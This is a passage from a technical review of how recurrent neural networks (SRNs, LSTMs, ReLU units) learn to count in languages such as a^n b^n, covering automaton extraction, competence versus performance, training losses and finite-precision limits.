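| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, when first learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, when first learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

In the fourth network, a tiny change in the weights greatly changed the size of the extracted machine. After 371 passes through the data, the network had learned every training string, and the finer lattice gave a machine with 2,564 states. After one more pass, which moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, the machine had four states.

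The test would be less decisive for a counting network. In the hypothetical network, 200 cells per unit give a machine of 28 states and 500 cells give one of 32. The number of counts that a grid can separate grows only with the logarithm of its resolution, so this network adds only four states even though its count is unbounded, while the second data set's network added 540. Blair and Pollack judged their fifth network regular although its machine changed from 21 states to 7. By that standard, a change from 28 to 32 would probably not look like a sign that the network is not regular.

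These figures cover only legal strings. Blair and Pollack's procedure applies both symbols in every state, so it would also run a counting network on strings such as abbab. A network trained on prediction never receives such strings, and its behaviour on them could add any number of states. An analyst could detect counting better by restricting the extraction to a^n b^n and checking, over several resolutions, whether each tenfold refinement adds the same number of states.

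### One hundred states or four eigenvectors

Wiles and colleagues compare two descriptions of the hill-climbing network that reached depth 49. A finite-state description has 100 states, while a dynamical description uses just four eigenvectors and the match between contraction at the attractor and expansion at the repeller.

The comparison rests on Walter Savitch's idea that a finite set of strings can be simpler to describe as part of an infinite language. His example is the set of strings with an odd number of a's and at most 10^10 symbols. A machine that accepts exactly these strings is enormous because it has to keep track of the length. Without the length limit, two states are enough. Similarly, a rule that works for every n is shorter than a table that stops at n = 49.

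However, the counts of 100 states and four eigenvectors measure different things. To predict what the network does, an analyst needs the directions and eigenvalues of the four eigenvectors, the positions of two fixed points and the position of the threshold line. That makes fourteen real numbers for two hidden units, one more than the network's thirteen weights. Some of these numbers also need many digits, since a slight misalignment ends the counting early. The 100-state table is so repetitive that an instruction to count up to 49 and back down can replace it.

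The dynamical description is more useful than the table because it shows how its numbers are related, so an analyst can work out what happens when the rates or the alignment are wrong. The instruction to count to 49 compresses the table equally well, but it does not explain why the number is 49.

The eigenvector description also assumes that F_b has a repeller, so it does not fit the hill-climbing network that counted with two attractors.

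### When extraction is justified

Strictly speaking, each of these networks is a finite-state machine because its activations have finite precision. Two single-precision activations between 0 and 1 can take about 10^18 pairs of values, which is too many to list, but a network visits very few of them.

A theorem also addresses when a modest number of cells is enough. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the smallest deterministic machine for that computation. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, the computation has to be robust, and each state of the machine then corresponds to a closed region of the network's state space that has some interior and does not overlap the others. The regions need an interior because small amounts of noise must not change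 the output, so the states around any state that the network uses must behave as it does.

Since the regions do not overlap, a fine enough grid separates them. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues explain in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that Casey showed a finite number of equal cells always suffices, which justifies the extraction method of Giles and colleagues for such networks. Casey also showed that noise restricts recurrent networks to finite-state computation, a result Maass and Orponen later proved in a more general form. Casey's original proof contained a technical error, and *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) gives a valid proof.

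The theorem covers a counting network that works reliably up to a fixed depth. With the hypothetical network's eigenvalues and a maximum depth of 16, the two closest a-states, those for 14 and 16, are 0.0014 apart. Cells of 0.001 keep them separate, and an extraction at that resolution could be exact for every string up to the maximum depth. For an unlimited counter, the distances between states shrink towards zero, no finite grid can separate all the states, and the theorem does not apply.

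Tiňo and colleagues report Casey's result that a loop in the finite-state machine implies an attracting set in the network. Any finite-state machine must enter a loop if it reads enough a's in a row. In a robust network of limited depth, the states around the attractor of F_a make up that loop, and they represent all counts of a's too high for the network to track.

### What extraction does better

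Extraction has worked best on regular languages. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, trained networks on short strings and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The networks often classified every test string correctly. They observed that a network trained for long enough can become a true finite automaton because of its attractors. Each state of such a network attracts nearby points, so small errors disappear, whereas errors in a counting network grow with every b.

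The extracted machine can be better than the network. Tiňo and colleagues describe networks that handle short strings correctly but fail on long ones, because the regions that represent the machine's states gradually break down. An analyst can still extract the correct machine from such a network. Blair and Pollack cite Omlin and Giles (1996), who extracted automata by clustering the activations of the state units, as an example of researchers who regard the automaton as superior to the network it came from. Kolen agreed that his objections may not matter to an engineer who only wants the machine and discards the network.

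A counting network that generalizes usually outperforms the automaton extracted from it. At any workable resolution, the machine extracted from the hypothetical network fails before the network does. Running both on each depth in turn until they first disagree shows where the machine fails. At a cell width of 0.01, this takes thirteen strings.

The linear analysis has no such built-in check, and it is accurate only near the fixed points, where the maps are almost linear. An extracted machine doesn't depend on this approximation, because it records where the state went even in regions where the maps are curved.

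Researchers can also use finite machines to establish facts about a network that those machines cannot describe completely. Blair and Pollack's second network seems not to be regular, but from the first few machines extracted from it, they could infer that it rejects every string ending in 1 and accepts every repetition of 10. A linear analysis of a few fixed points would not easily yield such facts about strings of all lengths.

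Nearly all the dynamical analyses of counting used networks with two or three hidden units, where an analyst can draw the state space and see whether a fixed point lies on a line. Regular grids do not scale well either. With 100 divisions per unit, a grid for ten units has 10^20 cells, and Blair and Pollack did not claim that their method was efficient in higher dimensions. Other extraction methods adapt the regions to the data. Jacobsson's *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006) presented an algorithm that produces a sequence of increasingly refined stochastic machines. He tried it on a very large network, a chaotic system and a network trained on a context-free language. In his view, extraction allows deeper and more general analysis than the more or less ad hoc methods that researchers usually apply to trained networks.

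### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, or knowledge of a grammar, from their performance, which also depends on memory and attention. People lose track of deeply nested sentences, but many linguists still credit them with a grammar that allows any depth of nesting. Wiles and colleagues ask whether the same argument holds for recurrent networks. They grant that noise would make any such network fail on deep strings. But they take the matched contraction and expansion, and the network's success beyond the training depth, as evidence that its competence is for a non-regular language.

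Rodriguez had made a similar conjecture in 1995. In *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language*, he argued that the dynamics of his depth-16 network reflect the structure of the task even though the network does not handle strings of every length. Earlier networks had handled a few levels of nesting, but he saw that they might have been doing only what a finite-state machine could do, in which case any resemblance to human performance would be accidental. He meant to rule this out by explaining how his network keeps track of depth.

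Rodriguez and Elman emphasize the limits more. They trained a network to predict letters in a language with one level of center-embedding, and found that it could do limited counting and sometimes generalize to longer strings. Among other properties, they analysed the loss of information as a state approaches an attractor, a loss that is part of the counting mechanism.

The competence argument works well for an ordinary computer program with a stack. If the program runs out of memory at depth 1,000, more memory lets it go deeper without any change to the program. With the same weights, the exact linear counter can count more than twice as deep in double precision as in single precision, so its limit also comes from the hardware.

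The trained networks, by contrast, are limited mostly by their weights. Rodriguez's network would fail even with unlimited precision, because its rates would still be mismatched.

The linear model shows what such networks would do on very long strings. Suppose first that the alignment is perfect and only the rates are off. The number of b's that the network expects then grows in proportion to the number of a's, with the ratio

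```
b's expected per a  =  ln(1/|λ|) / ln|μ|
```

where λ and μ are the eigenvalues for the a's and the b's. For Rodriguez's network the ratio is about 0.92, and for the network trained by Wiles it is about 1.05. In the long run, the first would expect about 8% too few b's and the second about 5% too many. No finite-state machine can do this for every n, so the languages are not regular, but neither of them is a^n b^n.

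If the alignment is at all imperfect, the expected number of b's stops changing once the run of a's is long enough, as in the earlier example that settled on ten b's. A finite-state machine can do the same. Training is very unlikely to produce a perfect alignment, so a typical trained network with unlimited precision would behave this way, and its weights, taken literally, specify a finite-state language.

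A defender of the competence claim can reply that it concerns the mechanism, and that slight errors in the weights are an ordinary limit on performance. Training also gives a reason to compare the network with a^n b^n rather than a neighbouring language, since it reduced the network's error on a^n b^n strings. This is a reasonable way to describe what the network has partly learned. But it treats the weight errors as incidental, although they determine how deep the network can count. It also makes the claim hard to test, because any failure on a deeper string can count as an error of performance.

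The weaker claim, that the network is a limited counter, also explains why networks trained to depth 11 succeed on strings of depth 16 or 25, and it doesn't extend to strings on which they fail. Running a trained network again with the same weights but more digits of precision could separate the two kinds of limit. The extra digits would be like pencil and paper for a person, which can help with a sentence too deeply nested to follow by ear. The eigenvalues of Rodriguez's network suggest that the extra digits would make almost no difference there.

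## The same language learned by LSTM and ReLU networks

The SRNs of the 1990s counted with logistic units, whose activations stay between 0 and 1. Later researchers trained networks on the same language and related ones, using units whose values have no upper limit. Such a unit can add a fixed amount for each a and subtract it for each b, so it does not need a contraction that an expansion later undoes. These networks have counted further than the SRNs but have also failed to learn to count without limit, which suggests that the exponential growth of errors during the expansion was not the only thing limiting the SRNs.

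### Counting by addition

Suppose that a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns a negative total input into 0, has a weight r on its own previous value, gains p on each a and loses q on each b:

```
on a:   h(t) = max(0, r·h(t-1) + p)
on b:   h(t) = max(0, r·h(t-1) - q)
```

With r, p and q all equal to 1, the unit goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 on aaabbb. A threshold at 0.5 separates 0 from every other count, so the unit predicts the end of the string at any depth. F_a has no fixed point here, because each a adds 1 to any value. The slope is 1 for all positive values, so counts that differ by 1 continue to differ by 1.

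Rodriguez's criterion of matched rates leads to the same weight. The eigenvalues for the a's and the b's must multiply to 1. Both are r in this unit, so r is 1 or -1. With r = -1 the second a would cancel the first, so r must be 1. His other criterion, the alignment of two fixed points, has no counterpart in this unit.

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, derive what remains in the unit after n a's and n b's. In the notation used here it is

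```
max( 0, (p·r^n - q)·(1 + r + r² + ... + r^(n-1)) )
```

If r is 1, the remainder is n·(p - q) or 0, so a mismatch between the two steps causes an error proportional to n. An error in r is more serious. If p = q = 1 and r exceeds 1 by a small ε, the remainder is about ε·n² at first and grows exponentially once n is much larger than 1/ε. If r is slightly below 1, F_a has an attractor again, at p/(1 - r). The unit is then a monotonic counter like some of the SRNs, but its attractor is very distant, at 10,000 for r = 0.9999 and p = 1.

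The table compares this additive counter with the exact oscillating counter described earlier, whose second unit has a self-weight of -2. In each column, one weight has an error of the stated size and the others are exact. The error makes the b step too large in the first column and reduces the magnitude of the self-weight in the others. The threshold is 0.5 for the additive counter and 0.2 for the oscillating one.

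| Error | Depth, additive (b step) | Depth, additive (self-weight) | Depth, oscillating (self-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 70 | 13 |
| 0.0001% | 500,000 | 707 | 21 |

With a 1% error in its self-weight, the additive counter counts no deeper than the oscillating one. Making the self-weight a hundred times more accurate multiplies the additive counter's depth by ten but adds only six to eight levels to the oscillating counter's.

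### The LSTM cell

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, puts gates around an additive store. Each cell has a stored value c and an output h:

```
c(t) = f·c(t-1) + i·g
h(t) = o·tanh( c(t) )
```

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o are logistic units, and g is a tanh unit with values between -1 and 1. All four depend on the current symbol and the previous outputs. If f and i are near 1, and g is near 1 on each a and near -1 on each b, c counts up on each a and down on each b. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) matches the gates to the operations of a counter machine. Setting only i to 0 leaves the count unchanged, and setting both f and i to 0 clears it.

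The forget gate plays the role of r. A logistic unit never quite reaches 1, so in exact arithmetic the count always decays slightly. A total input of 9.2 gives f = 0.9999, which by the table above allows a depth of about 70. In single precision, rounding helps because f becomes exactly 1 once its total input exceeds about 17.

The LSTM's stored value c is unbounded, but its output h depends on tanh(c), which rounds to 1 in single precision once c exceeds about 9. Dave and colleagues see this as a problem because a classifier that reads only h cannot distinguish large counts. It need not be a problem for a^n b^n, where the network only has to distinguish a remaining count of 1 from a count of 0, for which tanh gives 0.76 and 0.

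In 2001 Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs to predict the next symbol in a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n. According to Dave and colleagues, the networks learned both languages but had limited success with longer strings. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav studied which recurrent networks can count when their values have finite precision. El-Naggar and colleagues summarize the result as showing that LSTMs and ReLU networks can count indefinitely, but gated recurrent units (GRUs) and SRNs with squashing units cannot. A GRU has gates, as an LSTM does, but its new state is a weighted average of its old state and a tanh value, so it must stay between -1 and 1.

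Weiss and colleagues also trained LSTMs on a^n b^n. The networks did not find the general solution and began to fail at depths as low as 256. By the same calculation as in the table, a single additive counter would first fail at that depth if it leaked about 8 millionths of its value at each time step, or if its increment and decrement differed in size by 0.2%.

### Conditions for exact counting

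*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* studies an even simpler network, a single linear unit without the ReLU's cut-off at 0. The unit must end at 0 exactly when a string has equally many opening and closing brackets, in any order. It does so if and only if its recurrent weight is 1 and its steps are equal (p = q).

A few short strings prove that r = 1 and p = q are necessary. Because () must end at 0, q = r·p. Both (()) and ()() must also end at 0, and equating their final values gives p + q = r·(p + q). Hence r = 1, unless p = -q. That exception is ruled out because the first equation would then make r = -1, and the unbalanced string (( would also end at 0. With r = 1, the first equation gives p = q.

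In networks trained on strings of 2, 4 or 8 symbols, the weights came closer to these values as the strings got longer, but did not reach them. In one experiment, the networks had to classify strings by whether they had more opening brackets than closing ones, the same number or fewer. On strings of 50 symbols, networks without a bias term averaged 51% accuracy after training on strings of 2 symbols, 67% after strings of 4 and 86% after strings of 8.

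For the ReLU unit, El-Naggar and colleagues prove that exact counting requires r = 1, p = q and p > 0. Their version of the task ignores surplus closing brackets, because the unit's output cannot go below 0. They trained single-unit networks on 10,000 properly nested bracket strings of 2 to 50 symbols, and counted a test string as correct only if the network was right at every step. The table gives average results for the runs that converged, and the results for a network whose weights they set by hand.

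| Starting weights | Loss | Runs that converged | Correct, 52–100 symbols | Correct, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no training | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Random | squared error | 12 of 35 | 62.4% | 0.4% |
| Random | cross-entropy | 6 of 10 | 83.9% | 8.3% |
| Exact, then trained | squared error | 10 of 10 | 76.1% | 1.2% |
| Exact, then trained | cross-entropy | 10 of 10 | 95.5% | 2.9% |

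Cross-entropy is a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The last two rows are the most informative because those networks started with a perfect solution and lost it during training, so a failure to find the solution cannot explain the result. El-Naggar and colleagues then varied the self-weight and the ratio of the two steps around their exact values and computed the loss at each setting. Neither loss was lowest at the exact values.

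They do not say why, but the output unit may be the reason. It is logistic, so it can approach its targets of 0 and 1 but never reach them. Whenever brackets are open, a larger h moves the output closer to its target of 1, and brackets are open about 95% of the time in the training set. Counts that are slightly too high therefore lower the loss at most steps. The best trained networks did tend to count too high, with self-weights above 1.

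Training moves the ReLU networks away from the exact solution because the loss is lower nearby. This explanation doesn't need the bifurcation border, which Bodén and colleagues blamed for the instability of the SRNs. Crossing r = 1 changes a ReLU unit's behaviour in the very long run, but hardly affects a string of 50 symbols. A unit with a self-weight of 1.0005 magnifies an error by only 5% over a hundred b's, whereas an SRN can magnify one more than twentyfold over nine, as described earlier. Lower loss nearby may also have drawn the SRNs away from a solution, in addition to their more severe instability.

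El-Naggar and colleagues report that LSTMs converge reliably on such data but systematically underestimate counts, which is what a forget gate slightly below 1 would produce. El-Naggar (2024), in *What Really Counts*, also found that different types of network fail differently, and that training spoils weights that start out correct. El-Naggar then built a module that holds a whole-number counter and gave it artificial gradients so that backpropagation could train the network around it. Networks with the module did better than the standard ones.

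### A loss with the exact counter at its minimum

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) asked the same question about LSTMs and a^n b^n itself. Lan and colleagues hand-built an LSTM with three hidden units, following the method of Weiss and colleagues. It gives the right probabilities at every step for any n.

They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty on large weights and the stopping rule. The network with the lowest validation loss had trained on 950 strings with a maximum n of 21. It handled every n up to 72. At n = 73 it predicted the end of the string one b too early, and the one of its three stored values that had been counting dropped slightly below 0 near the end. A single additive counter would also first fail at n = 73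 if it leaked one part in 10,000 per step, or if its step up for each a and its step down for each b differed by 0.7%.

After training to depth 21, the network reached depth 72, which is much better generalization than most SRNs showed. But it was chosen from a large search over configurations, partly by its performance on a validation set with n from 22 to 71. It fails just beyond this range, which may reflect how it was chosen, though with one network this could be a coincidence.

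To see what the training objective favours, Lan, Chemla and Katzir computed the loss on a grid of networks around the hand-built one, in a plane defined by two random directions. They compared three penalties added to the cross-entropy:

- L1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights;
- L2, the sum of their squares;
- the number of bits it takes to write the weights down.

When the penalty was the number of bits, the minimum in the plane was the exact counter. With an L1 or L2 penalty, it was a different network, which had a lower training loss but a worse test score. Without any penalty, training can lower the cross-entropy by fitting chance features of the sample, such as how often each n occurs.

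The third penalty comes from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Lan, Chemla and Katzir write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, whereas 637/1000 takes 43. L1 and L2 instead penalize a weight's size, and a small number can have many digits. They also work against the LSTM's counting mechanism, because a forget gate needs a large total input to stay close to 1 and these penalties push the weights that supply it towards 0. The description-length penalty can stay small for large whole-number weights, since they are still short to write down.

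The evidence covers only a plane through one network, which is a tiny part of the space of weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir acknowledge that a perfect counter could be an optimum under L1 or L2 elsewhere in that space, or that a worse network could have a shorter description. The new loss also changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had used an evolutionary search instead. It produced small networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n and other languages, and they proved that many of these networks are correct for every input.

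Tonkes and colleagues also replaced both the gradient and the objective when they trained networks by hill-climbing in 1998, and their networks also counted further. But rewarding depth only helps at the depths the experimenter tests, while a preference for short descriptions favours an exact rule that works at every depth. This preference works for additive units because an exact counter can have weights as simple as 1 and -1. With two logistic units, the positions of the fixed points depend on exponentials. Aligning them precisely would generally take weights with many digits, so preferring short descriptions would discourage deep counting.

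The training objective is therefore one cause of limited generalization in both the 1990s networks and the later ones. Bodén and colleagues' SRNs could predict every training string even when their rates and alignment were only roughly right. An LSTM can do the same with a small leak, and the leak may even lower its loss.

### Near misses

Dave and colleagues tested LSTMs on recognizing legal strings instead of predicting symbols. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Their languages included a^n b^n c^n but not a^n b^n.

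The result in this task depends on which illegal strings the experimenter chooses. Dave and colleagues used random strings, strings whose edit distance from a legal string was at most a quarter of its length, and near misses such as a^(n-1) b^(n+1) c^n. They also trained only the output layer in some networks, leaving the recurrent weights at their random starting values. The table shows average accuracy on a^n b^n c^n over ten runs. The second-order networks are of the general type that Bodén and Blair used.

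| Illegal strings | LSTM, trained | LSTM, random recurrent weights | Second-order, trained | Second-order, random recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| Few edits | 90.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% | 69.7% |
| Near misses | 74.4% | 74.5% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

An LSTM whose recurrent layer has learned nothing about counting can still distinguish a^n b^n from random strings with 93% accuracy, so a score of 99% on that test is poor evidence that a network counts. Training the recurrent layer made no difference to average accuracy when the test used near misses instead, although the best of the ten LSTMs reached 87.5%.

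Dave and colleagues also plotted the stored values of LSTMs trained on nested brackets. During a run of opening brackets, a stored value moved steadily in one direction, as a counter should. At a closing bracket, the count collapsed and the stored value began to follow the output instead. They attribute this to the training objective, which acts on the stored value only through the bounded output.

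Accuracy stayed roughly level between 41 and 500 symbols, which Dave and colleagues read as generalization. But a counter with a small error per step should get worse as strings get longer, so level accuracy well below 100% suggests that the networks were relying on other cues. Dave and colleagues also go too far in concluding that second-order networks lack a mechanism for counting. Bodén and Blair's second-order networks counted to limited depths by oscillating or spiralling, and in the table the second-order networks do better than the LSTMs on near misses.

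The prediction task used in the 1990s is less prone to this problem. A network that predicts another b after a^n b^(n-1) and the end of the string after a^n b^n has distinguished a legal string from the same string with one b missing. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it must make this distinction at every depth for which it gets credit.

### What the arithmetic allows

The additive counter needs far less precision than the oscillating one, but finite precision still limits it. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so a unit that adds 1 for each a stops at 16,777,216 and responds to any longer run of a's with that many b's. The exact oscillating counter, using the same 24 binary digits, stopped at depth 24. Adding one digit doubles the additive counter's range but extends the oscillating counter's by only one level.

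The rounding example comes from *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026), which traces contradictory results about recurrent networks to different assumptions about arithmetic. These networks can compute anything a Turing machine can if they use exact fractions of any length, but they recognize only regular languages at any fixed precision. Nowak and colleagues list Weiss and colleagues' 2018 paper among those that assume finite precision without specifying the details. Weiss and colleagues' claim that LSTMs can count indefinitely holds only if the stored value can grow without single units being lost to rounding.

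In practice the trained LSTMs failed at depths of 73 and 256, far short of 16 million. As with Rodriguez's SRN, the accuracy of the weights set the limit, rather than the precision of the arithmetic.

Nowak and colleagues work out the consequences for diagonal state-space models, a class of recurrent network related to the language-model architecture Mamba. At each step, a unit multiplies its value by one number and adds another. Both numbers depend on the input, and the other units in the layer do not affect the unit. The counting here is modular, such as deciding whether a string of 0's and 1's has an even number of 1's.

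If the multipliers are never negative, no such model can track odd and even in floating-point arithmetic for strings of every length. Multiplying by a nonnegative number, adding and rounding never move a larger value below a smaller one. When the same update repeats, the value can therefore only keep rising, keep falling or stay put, and with finitely many values available it must eventually stop changing. To track odd and even, it would have to alternate forever. For the same reason, a logistic unit with a positive self-weight cannot alternate.

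A multiplier of -1 removes the obstacle because the value can then switch sides at every step, as in the oscillating SRNs. Unsigned integer arithmetic also removes it, because values wrap around to 0 after the largest one, so repeatedly adding 1 makes a unit cycle through the same values. Nowak and colleagues say in their abstract that this allows a counter for every even modulus, but a corollary in their appendix restricts it to powers of 2. Counting modulo 6, for example, is impossible in either arithmetic.

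A model with nonnegative multipliers can still handle a^n b^n to a great depth by adding and subtracting 1 with a multiplier of 1, which preserves order and works until the value reaches 2^24. The result is also about which weights exist, and Nowak and colleagues make no claim about whether training would find them.

They add that what a network can count is well defined only once the order of operations is fixed. In single precision, (1 + 2^24) - 2^24 is 0, but 1 + (2^24 - 2^24) is 1. Hardware and compilers may regroup additions to save time, so near the limit of precision the same weights can give different counts on different machines.
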